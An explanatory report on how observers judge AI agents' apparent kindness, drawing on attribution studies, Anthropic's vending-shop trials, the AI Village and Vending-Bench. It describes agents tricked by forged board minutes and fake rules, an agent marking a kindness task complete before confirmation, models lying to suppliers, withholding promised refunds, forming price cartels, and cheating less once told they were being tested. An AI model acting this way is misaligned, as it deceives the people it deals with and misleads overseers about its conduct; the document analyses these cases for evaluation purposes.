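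The researchers also tried to show that beliefs about motives cause the preference for AI. They told some of 601 participants that the AI or the executive had previously put financial gain ahead of ethical guidelines. They expected this to remove the AI's advantage, but both lost support about equally. People's willingness to buy the company's shoes fell from 4.85 to 3.49 out of 7 when an AI did the checking, and from 4.53 to 3.19 when an executive did. Participants still thought the AI had weaker ulterior motives than an executive with the same record (4.84 against 5.34), so the experiment cannot establish whether motives explain the preference. It does suggest that a bad record reduces support for an AI about as much as for a person.

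The shop agent earns no bonus and will never need a favour from the customer, so an onlooker can reasonably rule out those selfish reasons for the free chocolate. Kindness is only one of the remaining explanations. The agent may also have given in to pressure, lost track of its costs or followed an instruction about new customers.

### Clever, therefore good

People also seem to treat intelligence as a sign of good character. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine experiments. In the first, 331 British adults read either that experts expected AI to surpass human intelligence or that experts expected it never to match human intelligence. Those who read that AI would surpass humans rated the morality of future AI at 3.20 out of 7, compared with 2.57 in the other group. Both groups still expected AI to be less moral than an average human.

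Some of this makes sense, since it takes intelligence to know what people consider wrong and to predict who will be hurt. Myers and Everett therefore asked separately about moral competence, which includes that sort of knowledge, and moral motivation, meaning the desire to help, avoid harm and be fair. They told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they were. In one experiment, 362 people read about either an invented AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. Each started with very low intelligence and became superhuman after a scientific breakthrough. Participants expected both to become more morally competent and more motivated to do good, but the increase in motivation was about twice as large for the AI as for Tom. Some of that difference may be because the AI's motivation was rated low to begin with, since it is hard to imagine a very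 unintelligent program caring about fairness.

In the last experiment, 365 people said directly how much the boost in intelligence would change the AI or the man. They expected both to become more morally motivated, to about the same degree. They also expected both to become more trustworthy and more dangerous, so people who think an intelligent AI means well do not necessarily feel safe with it.

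An onlooker may assume from one fluent email that the shop agent is too capable to have overlooked the price of chocolate. The onlooker may then assume that such a capable agent must also care about its customers, and so see the gift as both deliberate and well meant.

Myers and Everett accept that the inference may often be correct today. They cite evidence that more capable AI systems tend to agree more closely with human moral intuitions, but attribute this largely to developers' efforts in safety training. A capable model without that training would break the pattern, and someone who judged it by its intelligence would not expect this.

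They also argue that training with human feedback makes a model behave as people prefer without giving it any intrinsic concern for their welfare, so participants who inferred moral motivation may have gone too far. That may be right if motivation means inner concern. On a behavioural definition, however, a trained tendency to avoid harming people still counts as a disposition, and testing for it means examining the model's conduct, not its intelligence.

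Myers and Everett (2025) reported in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* that people expect AI advisors to judge acts by their overall consequences more than human advisors do, and distrust advisors that judge this way. Someone with this expectation might be especially struck by an agent that spends its operator's money on one unhappy customer. This is a guess based on Jones and Davis's theory that unexpected acts seem the most revealing.

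### Following orders

Instructions make a large difference to whom people blame. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had British and American participants read short stories in which someone hacks bank accounts and causes financial losses. The stories varied in who did the hacking and who had decided on it. Participants rated how much blame each party deserved, from 0 to 100.

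| Story | Blame on the AI | Blame on the human |
|---|---|---|
| A user orders an AI to make money by hacking accounts | 47 | 87 |
| A user asks an AI to make money, and it chooses to hack | 74 | 50 |
| An AI decides for itself to seek money, and hacks | 73 | 49 |
| An AI orders a person to make money by hacking accounts | 57 | 87 |
| An AI asks a person to make money, and the person chooses to hack | 26 | 94 |

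Participants blamed the AI over a third less in stories where it was ordered to hack than in those where it chose the method itself. They showed no such leniency toward a person who obeyed the same order from an AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as free to refuse and an AI as largely under its user's control. Yet participants blamed the AI almost equally whether it had chosen only the method or the goal as well.

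Other versions of the story added the AI's developer, a company that had either ignored the results of its safety tests or failed to run them. Participants then attributed less to the user, but their judgment of the AI barely changed. People who learn that another human was involved may therefore reconsider the humans in the story but not the machine.

These participants took orders into account, while the viewers in the robot speech experiment mostly ignored them when inferring an attitude. This may be because one group was judging blame, which concerns responsibility for an outcome, and the other was judging what the actor is like. Horstmann and Krämer found a similar split within a single experiment, where the explanation for the feedback affected whom participants held responsible but not how sociable they thought the robot was. This pattern is far from a rule, because viewers did make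 allowances when deciding how much they liked the robot speaker. Even so, a reviewer might correctly report that the company ordered a giveaway and still think the agent is generous.

All of the stories involved harm, so they don't show whether an instruction reduces an AI's credit for a good act as much as it reduces the blame for a bad one. It could well reduce credit less, given the earlier finding that people still think well of human helpers whose role requires them to help.

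### Judging one AI by another

People may judge an agent before it does anything, based on what another AI did. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) had about 720 Americans read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a person. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software so that the damage would excuse it for falling behind with its work. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and kept working. Participants then rated how likely the assistant, and others of its kind, were to do various immoral things.

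Participants who read about the sabotage thought worse of the assistant and of its whole group. On a seven-point scale, their average rating for chatbot assistants in general was 3.93, compared with 2.74 among those who read about the ordinary download. The ratings for human assistants were 3.49 and 2.67, and the difference between the effects for chatbots and humans was not statistically reliable.

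The second study, with 684 participants, named the assistant Ezal and asked participants for their opinions of AIs and humans in general. Ezal's misconduct lowered their opinion of AIs when Ezal was an AI, but did not lower their opinion of humans when Ezal was a human. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike than they see humans.

Generalising in this way is sometimes reasonable. If two shops run their agents on the same model, a tendency that one agent shows under several different prompts will probably appear in the other. But "all AIs" also includes systems that other developers trained differently, and one chatbot's sabotage is weak evidence about those. Someone who has read about such a case may wrongly suspect an agent that treats customers well.

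Manoli and colleagues compared misconduct only with ordinary work, so we cannot tell from their results whether one agent's kindness makes people think better of other agents. Any such effect may be smaller than the effect of misconduct, since people usually give bad acts more weight than good ones when they judge morality.

### From stories to working agents

Most of these experiments asked people to judge an AI that did not exist.

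| Research | What participants saw | What the machine did |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Edwards | Video of a robot | Gave a scripted speech |
| Horstmann and Krämer | Video of a robot that seemed to be live | Praised or insulted them |
| *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* | Written story about a company's AI | Checked that the company kept to ethical standards |
| Myers and Everett (2026) | Written description of an AI | Nothing specific in most versions |
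| Carro and Lagnado | Written story about an AI agent | Hacked bank accounts |
| Manoli and colleagues | Written story about a chatbot or AI assistant | Sabotaged its colleagues or worked normally |
| Ladak and colleagues | Picture and short description of a real product | Nothing specific |

The hacking stories are the closest to an AI agent at work, but they make clear who decided what, which a real transcript often does not. People watched a machine behave only in the two robot experiments, and both robots were following a script.

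None of these studies checked people's judgments against measurements of how the machine behaves in other situations. Ladak and colleagues asked about real products, but only about their perceived capacities and moral standing. OmegaAI is fictional, so no one can test whether readers judged its motives correctly.

To make the comparison, researchers could start with an agent whose behaviour they had already measured. Suppose the shop agent gives free chocolate to 70% of customers who mention a terrible week and press for a gift, and to 65% of cheerful customers who press just as hard. Participants would read one exchange with an unhappy customer and then estimate both percentages. Someone who guessed 70% and 10% would be crediting the agent with a concern for unhappy people that its behaviour does not show. The opposite error is also possible. If the agent gave chocolate to only 10% of the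 cheerful customers, someone who guessed 70% and 65% would be overlooking a concern that it does show.

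## Reconstructing what the agent was asked to do

Someone judging a working agent can rarely measure how it treats hundreds of customers, but can often find out what its operator told it to do. They should check this before calling the agent kind, because the same gift to a customer may follow one shop's instructions and break another's.

### What a screenshot leaves out

The observer should start with the exact wording of the operator's instructions, including any later changes, because a screenshot of the free chocolate looks the same whether the company told the agent to make a profit or to give the chocolate away.

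The observer also needs to know what tools and information the agent had. Someone reading the exchange may assume the agent could see everything relevant, such as the cost of the chocolate and the promises it made last week. An agent that runs for weeks often depends on its own notes, which may omit both.

It matters who asked for the favour and how they asked. People who share screenshots often start at the funny or touching part, which leaves out earlier messages, such as an hour of nagging or a false claim to be the manager.

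The customer who posts the exchange got the chocolate, but the company took a loss that appears only in accounts she has never seen. In other cases, another customer loses out, or the agent takes up a stranger's time.

With these facts, the observer can estimate what an agent with the same tools and information would have done if it had followed the operator's legitimate instructions. If this compliant agent would also have given the chocolate away, the gift is evidence of obedience but only weak evidence of generosity. If it would have charged, the real agent departed from its instructions, though pressure or error may be the cause rather than generosity. Instructions also often leave some choice. An agent forbidden to give refunds can refuse in one line, or it can help the customer claim from the manufacturer. Both replies are compliant, but the second is some evidence of a good disposition,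 which an observer would miss by dismissing it as mere obedience.

### The shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic published enough about the first phase of Project Vend for readers to recover most of these facts. The agent was nicknamed Claudius, and its system prompt included an instruction to generate profits and a warning that Claudius would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The prompt also described Claudius as the owner of the vending machine, so Claudius had reason to treat the stock as its own, unlike a cashier handing out an employer's goods.

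Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change prices, talk to customers on Slack and email contacts it took to be wholesalers. It had no software for tracking customers, and its full history was too long for the model to process at once.

The people asking for favours were Anthropic employees, many of whom immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. Lewis-Kraus's *What Is Claude?* reports that some used discount codes they had made up, and one got 100% off. In CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, says a colleague tricked Claudius out of $200 by claiming it had already promised a discount. Claudius may have treated the made-up codes and the supposed promise as debts. If so, it was a victim of fraud, like a shopkeeper who honours a forged voucher, and was not being generous.

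Other discounts involved no deception. Claudius offered Anthropic employees 25% off, and one of them questioned this because employees made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Since it had accepted the argument, ignorance of its customer base cannot explain why it resumed the discounts. It may have forgotten the decision, since Anthropic says learning and memory were substantial problems in this phase.

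According to Lewis-Kraus, an accidental cut-price sale of tungsten cubes reduced the shop's net worth by 17% in a single day. A compliant agent might still have offered some discounts, because shops use promotions to attract customers, but a free tungsten cube would be much harder to justify that way.

### Fewer discounts, more refunds

For the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius newer models, customer-tracking software and a constant display of what its stock had cost. It also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Seymour told Claudius that all financial decisions needed its approval and that nothing could be priced at a margin below 50%.

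After Seymour arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half, but Seymour also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It approved roughly 89% of Claudius's requests to go easy on customers and refused the rest, which numbered more than a hundred. Someone who saw only the drop in discounts and free items might miss this leniency and conclude that the agents had become tougher.

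Anthropic reports these changes as counts, so readers cannot tell whether customers received more or less money overall. The invented figures below are consistent with the reported changes and show how the total could rise.

| Concession | Average cost | Before Seymour | After Seymour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts | $3 | 100 ($300) | 20 ($60) |
| Free items | $5 | 20 ($100) | 10 ($50) |
| Refunds | $10 | 15 ($150) | 45 ($450) |
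| Store credits | $8 | 10 ($80) | 20 ($160) |
| Total | | $630 | $720 |

If the average refund were $3 instead of $10, the total would fall from $525 to $405. Some customers may also have been owed refunds, for example because their orders never arrived. An observer would need to know what had happened to an order before counting its refund as generosity.

It is also hard to tell what reduced the discounts. Besides adding Seymour, Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions, and it credits better prompts with helping to curb unwise discounts. Its employees had also begun to tire of pressing for deals. An agent that agrees to nine requests in ten gives away much less when people stop asking, even if its tendencies stay the same.

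### An offer of $10 an hour

In the same phase, an employee told Claudius that people were taking items from the fridge without paying. Claudius asked the employee to become its security officer and offered $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When someone else pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone, Claudius replied that the job would have needed the chief executive's approval anyway.

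An agent with a general concern for people's welfare would probably not offer a worker less than the law requires, so the offer counts against the idea that such concern motivated the discounts. This evidence is limited because Claudius may not have known the minimum wage, and an opening offer is not a final one. Claudius's prices could also be high. One customer complained to it about paying $15 for 120 grams of Swedish Fish candy, though that price may only have reflected the cost of importing it. Still, both cases are what one would expect if Claudius made concessions mainly to people who pushed for them.

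### "A friend who just wants to be nice"

After the second phase, Anthropic still suspected that training the models to be helpful had caused many of the shop's problems. It says the models made business decisions from something like the perspective of "a friend who just wants to be nice".

Much of what happened fits this description. Claudius gave discounts to people who asked for them, and Seymour approved most of its requests for leniency. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, Seymour called the idea brilliant. The agents dropped the plan only after another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

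The explanation fits some other episodes badly. A friend who wanted to be nice would have tried to get the soft drink for the customer who offered $100 for it, and would not have sent customers' payments to an invented account. Lewis-Kraus reports that, when customers complained about missing orders, Claudius accused an Andon Labs employee of unprofessional language and threatened to find another supplier of labour.

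Even where the description fits, we can't tell from it whether Claudius was responding to what people needed or only to what they asked for, or whether helpfulness training caused the behavior. To test the effect of that training, Anthropic would have had to run the shop with a similar model that lacked it, and it reported no such comparison.

### The Wall Street Journal newsroom

In November 2025 Anthropic let journalists at the Wall Street Journal try the shop for three weeks. Joanna Stern, who stocked the machine, described the trial in an article that To Vima republished. Her mock résumé for Claudius lists "Generosity" and a total disregard for profit margins among its skills. Claudius gave away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

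Claudius was again instructed to generate profits, and at first it kept to the rules. Then Stern opened the Slack channel to nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, took more than 140 messages to persuade Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then announced a free-for-all that was supposed to last a day. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, told Claudius it was breaking a company rule about disclosing someone's identity and demanded that it stop charging. The rule was fake, but Claudius set every price to zero.

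Anthropic then supplied a newer model and brought in Seymour, and for a while Claudius rejected requests for lower prices. Long responded with forged company documents, including minutes in which a board suspended Seymour's powers and all for-profit sales. The two agents eventually accepted the documents.

If the minutes had been genuine, a compliant agent would also have made everything free. Claudius appears to have been trying to obey the wrong people, which doesn't require any tendency to be generous. A more careful agent would have checked with Andon Labs first. Barry's demand deserved even more suspicion, because a rule about people's identities gives a shop no reason to stop charging for snacks.

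A later Andon Labs agent, Vendo, resisted a similar trick while buying supplies for a conference. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how about 25 Fortune journalists tested Vendo. One forged a letter on hotel stationery that named senior Fortune staff and told Vendo to treat a request as officially approved. Vendo refused, but it may have been objecting to the goods rather than the letter, since the journalists had also been asking for firearms and marijuana.

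Commentators on the Journal trial mostly avoided Stern's joke about generosity. The blog kottke.org used the headline *This AI Vending Machine Was Tricked Into Giving Away Everything*, and Wilkins, in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine*, called the result a disaster. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1313* lists it under "lack of capability or robustness", a label that software assigned, and names the Journal and Andon Labs as the harmed parties. Willison immediately thought of gullibility when he read about the first phase.

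These writers knew that the shop was supposed to make money and that its customers were trying to cheat it. Someone who had heard only that an AI gave a newsroom free snacks might well have chosen a kinder word than "tricked". But "tricked" also leaves out persistence, which may have mattered as much as deception, since Long's Soviet story took more than 140 messages.

### When kindness was the assignment

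Unlike Claudius, which was told to make a profit and gave things away, the agents in the AI Village were asked to be kind. The AI Village is a project run by the charity Sage in which a group of AI agents pursue shared goals on the open internet. Its co-creator, Adam Binksmith, sent the agents a new goal on 22 December 2025. In his message, recorded in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), he gave them until the end of that week to do "as many (and as wonderful!) acts of kindness as you can" between them. The acts were to benefit a variety of people, and each would count only if the agents got confirmation that it was appreciated.

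On Christmas Day, one of the agents, Claude Opus 4.5, emailed Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs the events from the project's logs. The agent found Pike's address in the public record of a code change and wrote six paragraphs thanking him for his work. It checked that its sent folder had gone from 58 messages to 59, recorded "Act #3 COMPLETE" and began looking for a fourth recipient.

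Pike posted the email on Bluesky with an obscene reply. He condemned the people responsible for spending trillions and damaging the planet while having their machines thank him for striving for simpler software. "I can’t remember the last time I was this angry," he wrote.

The email named Claude Opus 4.5 as its author and the AI Village in its signature, but did not mention the agent's goal. Willison saw comments from people outraged at Anthropic, which had built the model but had nothing to do with the experiment. A reader who found the email touching could have made a similar mistake by crediting the model with spontaneous gratitude.

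The operator had asked for acts of kindness, so the fact that the agent sent one is little evidence that it would be kind without being asked, and no evidence that it would be unkind. The agent's choices about how to carry out the task are more informative, because Binksmith's message left the method open. The agent wrote to a stranger who had asked for nothing, and it marked the act complete before he could reply, although the instructions required that he appreciate it. It therefore fell short of the assignment in a way that favoured a high count over the recipient's wishes.

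While pursuing earlier goals that autumn, other Claude agents in the Village had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. This suggests that the agents were inclined to email strangers whatever the task. In *How the AI Village works*, Binksmith says that agents often overestimated how much their messages would benefit people, or failed to consider it. Agents now need the project's approval before they contact anyone who has not written to them first.

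Two other programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, complained about similar emails, and on 26 December Binksmith banned unsolicited messages. According to AI Digest's summary, the agents then stopped their campaigns and wrote a guide to kindness based on consent. Another Claude model wrote that summary and concluded that the agents "genuinely wanted to be kind". They may have, but they had also just been instructed to be kind and then to stop.

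### A form for the observer

The form below lists these checks in order, with answers for the email to Pike. An observer who cannot answer a question should write "unknown". If the instructions are missing, the observer should not assume that the agent was only obeying, or that it acted freely if there is no record of whether it was pressured.

| Question | Where to look | The email to Rob Pike |
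|---|---|---|
| What exactly did the operator tell the agent to do? | System prompt, goal messages, later corrections | Do as many acts of kindness as possible, counting only those that recipients confirm they appreciate |
| What could the agent do and see? | Tool list, the agent's notes, logs | It could send email and search the web, and needed no approval to write to strangers |
| Who asked for the favour, and how? | The whole conversation, including earlier messages | The operator asked for kind acts in general, and Pike asked for nothing |
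| Did the agent have reason to think it owed the favour? | Claimed promises, discount codes, company documents | No |
| Who benefited? | The recipient's own account | Pike was meant to, but the email angered him |
| Who paid, and how much? | Accounts, complaints, time spent | Pike paid in time and annoyance, and Sage paid to run the agent |
| What would a compliant agent have done? | The answers above | Done something kind and waited for confirmation before counting it |
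| What remains to be explained? | The difference between that and what happened | Why it chose unsolicited email and counted the act on sending |

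## Checking whether the kindness was a failure of skill

If an agent treated someone better than its instructions required, it may have been unable to treat them worse. An agent shows restraint only if it could have acted otherwise and understood what it stood to gain. For example, a shop agent that never overcharges tourists may be fair, or it may be unable to tell which customers are tourists.

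An honest sale is stronger evidence of scruples when an agent without them would have been more likely to cheat. Suppose an observer thinks an agent is equally likely to have scruples about overcharging or to have none. An agent with scruples never overcharges, while one without them overcharges whenever it notices the chance and manages to take it, which happens with probability c. After one honest sale, the probability that the agent has scruples is 1/(2 − c). If the agent is unskilled and c is 0.1, the sale raises the observer's confidence that it has scruples from 50% to only 53%. If the agent is skilled and c is 0.9, confidence rises to 91%.

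Lack of skill can also hide a good disposition. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written scenarios and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written scenarios, but when controlling the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The models often misunderstood their surroundings, so this is weak evidence that Haiku 5.5 is indifferent to children. But lack of skill doesn't excuse every failure. In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office that it knew or suspected it had entered.

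### Testing what the agent could have done

The easiest check is to ask a copy of the agent about the same situation. If the copy cannot tell that a customer is offering far too much, the original showed no restraint when it let the offer pass. But almost any current model can tell, and the agent in Anthropic's shop still missed the $100 offer for a six-pack. An agent may answer correctly when asked but fail to use that knowledge in the middle of a long job.

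A better test is therefore for the operator to plant an honest opportunity during the job, such as a wholesaler with a real discount, and see whether the agent takes it. If the agent overlooks it, it has probably overlooked dishonest opportunities too.

The operator can also improve the agent's tools and see whether the kind behaviour continues. If the free chocolate stops once the shop displays each item's cost beside its price, the agent probably had not understood what it was giving away. If the gifts continue, the agent was not giving them because it didn't know the cost, though it may still be giving in to pressure. The test works best with cheap items, because even a generous shopkeeper might think again on learning that a metal cube costs $90.

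The easiest change to make is to put a stronger model in the same role, but the result is the hardest to interpret. The stronger model is more skilled but was also trained differently, and either difference could explain a change in conduct. Giving the original model one additional tool avoids this problem.

### A year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, which helped to run Anthropic's shop, also has models run a simulated one. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for one simulated year. Andon tells the model in the system prompt that it will be judged "solely on your bank account balance" at the end, and that it should do whatever it takes to maximise that balance. The agent searches for wholesalers, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for its location. Some suppliers try to exploit it, others go out of business, and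 unhappy customers demand refunds. In the arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another, but Andon scores each agent separately.

The agent can make extra money by keeping refunds, lying to suppliers about what their rivals charge, or agreeing with competitors to keep prices high. An agent that does none of this may be honest, or it may not be good enough at business to think of it.

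Models often misremember prices, so Andon also has to decide whether a false statement was a lie or a mistake. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could read at that moment, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Claude Opus 5.5 lied by this standard when it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results to a new supplier as its previous distributor's prices. In another run, it told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35. Its current supplier had already refused it that discount, but the competitor matched the invented price.

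### From Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5.2

Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the older models in the series, refused to collude and called its strategy honest. The table shows what followed in 2026. Each balance is an average over several simulated years in which the model played alone.

| Model | Final balance | Conduct in Andon's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Kept a refund it had promised, lied to suppliers, organised a price cartel |
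| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Paid no refunds, invented rival quotes, formed cartels |
| Opus 4.8 | Much lower than Opus 4.7 | No lies found, fixed prices less often |
| Fable 5 | Well below Opus 4.7 | Lied to a supplier, started cartels, refused to commit insurance fraud |
| Opus 5 | $11,182 | Paid almost no refunds, invented quotes, proposed or joined cartels in all six arena games |
| Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Refused refunds, lied to suppliers, rejected collusion about thirty times |
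| Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | Placed small orders, bargained weakly, suspected a test |

Opus 4.6 plainly understood what it was gaining. An Inc. newsletter reports that it offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay it. According to the fan site Claude World, which retells Andon's findings, the model's review of its year listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies. It also won a 40% price cut from one supplier by claiming to buy more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, when it had been ordering from their competitors too. In the arena it recruited all three rivals into a cartel, and Futurism reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3. It also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and denied this months later.

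Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the lying or attempts to control rivals that Andon Labs had seen in Opus 4.6 and 4.7. But Opus 4.8 also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty, and it accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. A model that hardly bargains has little reason to invent a rival's quote, so Opus 4.8's honesty with suppliers deserves less credit than it seems to. Opus 4.8 did take part in price-fixing, though, and in one case raised its main drink prices by about 34% after agreeing to do so with competitors.

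Andon also ran Opus 4.8 with less reasoning before each step, and it earned much more, though still less than Opus 4.7. Andon suspects that the longer reasoning filled the model's working memory, so that it had to condense its history more than twice as often and forgot more. Comparing the two settings is a cleaner test than trying a new model, because the training stays the same while the skill changes. If the model lied to suppliers only in the more competent runs, its honesty in the less competent ones would look like incompetence. That explanation would be less likely if it were equally honest in both.

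Fable 5 got poor results and also behaved badly. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it was the only model to propose price-fixing in five arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it finished behind both. In Andon's other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. A gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally inclined to collude. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, so Opus 4.8 may have colluded less partly because it dealt with its rivals less. But the share of emails that tried to coordinate prices was also more than twice as high for Fable 5 as for Opus 4.8.

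Opus 5.5's refusals to collude are better evidence of restraint. It considered collusion about thirty times, so it had noticed the option, and its lies to suppliers show that it was capable of scheming. Those lies and its refusals to give refunds also show that its restraint did not extend to other areas.

Paying a supplier too much out of caution or poor bargaining is not a sign of generosity. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon's findings, describes how Fable 5.2 ordered too little to get wholesale prices, paid 40% more for the same goods and had trouble remembering things. Its suppliers might have thought it easy-going. The model also remembered reading the paper that described the test, and suspected that its suppliers and customers were part of the test. Andon attributes only some of its low score to an unwillingness to take risks.

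### A model that paid refunds and won

GPT-5.5 is a counterexample to the idea that decency in these tests came only from incompetence, which would mean that the most honest agents also made the least money. When Andon ran it against Opus 4.7 in the arena, each model received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items. GPT-5.5 refunded every customer and Opus 4.7 refunded none, yet GPT-5.5 made more money. It also quoted real prices to suppliers. Andon's one reservation was that GPT-5.5 had taken part in price cartels, although it never accepted an invitation to join one in the five later arena runs with Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

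Winning shows that GPT-5.5 could run the business, but it is less certain that the model understood what it would gain by withholding refunds. It must have known that a refund costs money, but it may have believed that paying refunds was good business because angry customers would stop buying. An operator could check this by telling a copy of the model that refunds have no effect on future sales. If the copy kept paying them, concern for future sales would be a poor explanation for the refunds.

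Refunds also seem to have been cheap. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 across six arena runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, paid $655 and still won. If that $655 also covers six runs, Sol spent about $109 a run, roughly 1% of the $9,619 it averaged when playing alone. Paying refunds is therefore decent but not much of a sacrifice, and Opus 5 gained very little by refusing them.

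Honesty with suppliers may have cost GPT-5.5 more. Playing alone, it averaged $7,524, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. Andon Labs found that the most successful models get good prices by bargaining persistently or finding better suppliers, and invented quotes sometimes bring prices down. GPT-5.5 may have given up money by quoting real prices, or it may have been worse at negotiating and would have earned less anyway.

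GPT-6 Astra is a stronger case. It averaged $15,515 when it ran alone, more than any Claude model in the table, and Andon Labs reports that it never lied, so weakness at business cannot explain its honesty. But GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family, averaged $14,428 while lying to suppliers, keeping goods it had not paid for and selling stock it had promised to withdraw. One honest model therefore does not guarantee that the developer's next model will be honest.

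Good conduct towards customers does not guarantee good conduct towards rivals either. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes an arena game in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the other agents not to sell drinks below $2.15. It then cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 sent an angry email but promised not to report Sol to the simulated management, because it considered the trick competitive rather than fraudulent. That promise alone doesn't show that Opus 5 was forgiving, because it had joined the price agreement itself and a report could have exposed its own part in it. Management never intervened in any case. When Opus 5 matched the lower price, Sol complained to management and demanded that Opus 5 be punished. Opus 5 also broke truces, 11 across all runs compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol.

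### Skill and training changed together

Opus 4.6 and 4.7 earned well and lied, Opus 4.8 earned badly and was more honest, and Opus 5 earned well and lied again. These first few Claude results suggest that the older models were honest because they were naive and that the newer ones became ruthless as they became skilled, but two other models don't fit this pattern. Fable 5 earned badly and still colluded, and GPT-6 Astra earned more than all of them without lying.

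Even a perfect match between earnings and misconduct would not show that skill caused the misconduct. Anthropic changed the training between releases, and the same training could have affected both. Andon Labs suggests that models behave badly when their training environments reward them for it. If a developer rewards a model for making money in simulated businesses, the model may learn both to negotiate well and to lie to suppliers. Safety training could also have made Opus 4.8 more honest while something unrelated made it worse at stocking a machine.

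We therefore cannot tell from the series how much of any one model's good conduct came from a lack of skill. The series does show that bad business sense is not enough to make a model harmless, and that a model can do well without cheating. To learn more about a particular model, Andon would need to vary its tools, memory or knowledge of costs without changing its training.

### Does ruthlessness in a game count?

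People disagree about whether ruthless play in Vending-Bench is evidence about a model's character. Those who doubt it point out that the customers do not exist and nobody loses money. The prompt makes the bank balance the only measure of success and includes an instruction to do whatever it takes. Bluffing at poker does not make someone a liar, and a helpful, honest model should be able to play a competitive game when it can tell the game from reality. Models often recognise that they are in a simulation, and Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 both mentioned this when deciding whether to misbehave.

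Others reply that bluffing is acceptable in poker because all the players have agreed to it. The Vending-Bench prompt does not mention deception, and many people would refuse to cheat a customer in such an exercise even if they knew only their earnings counted. An operator might also write "do whatever it takes" in a real system prompt without intending to authorise fraud, and an agent that has to be told not to lie will eventually work for an operator who forgot to include that instruction.

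Andon Labs' results give the second side some support. GPT-6 Astra played under the same rules without lying, so the instructions do not force a model to cheat. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon tried to make it, which suggests that the model does not drop all its scruples in a simulation. It treated price-fixing as more acceptable than fraud. Andon speculates that this may be because one is easier to detect than the other, but one evaluation is weak evidence for that.

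The doubters are still right to question how far the results carry over. In Sky News' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), the philosopher Henry Shevlin accepts that ordinary chatbots might lie to their users but thinks it less likely, because developers put models through final rounds of testing and reinforce good behaviour before releasing them. Vending-Bench is better evidence of how a model acts when it is told to maximise profit and suspects that the people it deals with aren't real than of how a chatbot treats its users. That evidence is useful to a company that plans to have an agent negotiate with suppliers.

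Honest play needs to be interpreted as cautiously as ruthless play, because a model that thinks it is in a test may behave well for the testers. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line telling Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, and the model's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%.

Testing agents in real businesses would remove part of the disagreement. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent their own companies and compete to make the most profit in the real world. Early companies include Same Day Funeral Programs, with two sales and a loss of $503, and Santa Picked Up, with four sales and a loss of $177. If the agents running them treat their few customers well, observers will again have to ask whether the agents are capable of treating them any other way.

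### An honest player of Diplomacy

Claude models had a gentler reputation in 2025, partly because the media company Every organised a series of games in which language models played Diplomacy. In this board game, seven powers compete for control of Europe before the First World War. Players negotiate in private and can break any promise, so deception is accepted. OpenAI's o3 won most often and was the most skilled deceiver. Claude Opus 4 was reluctant to lie, and some readers praised it for that.

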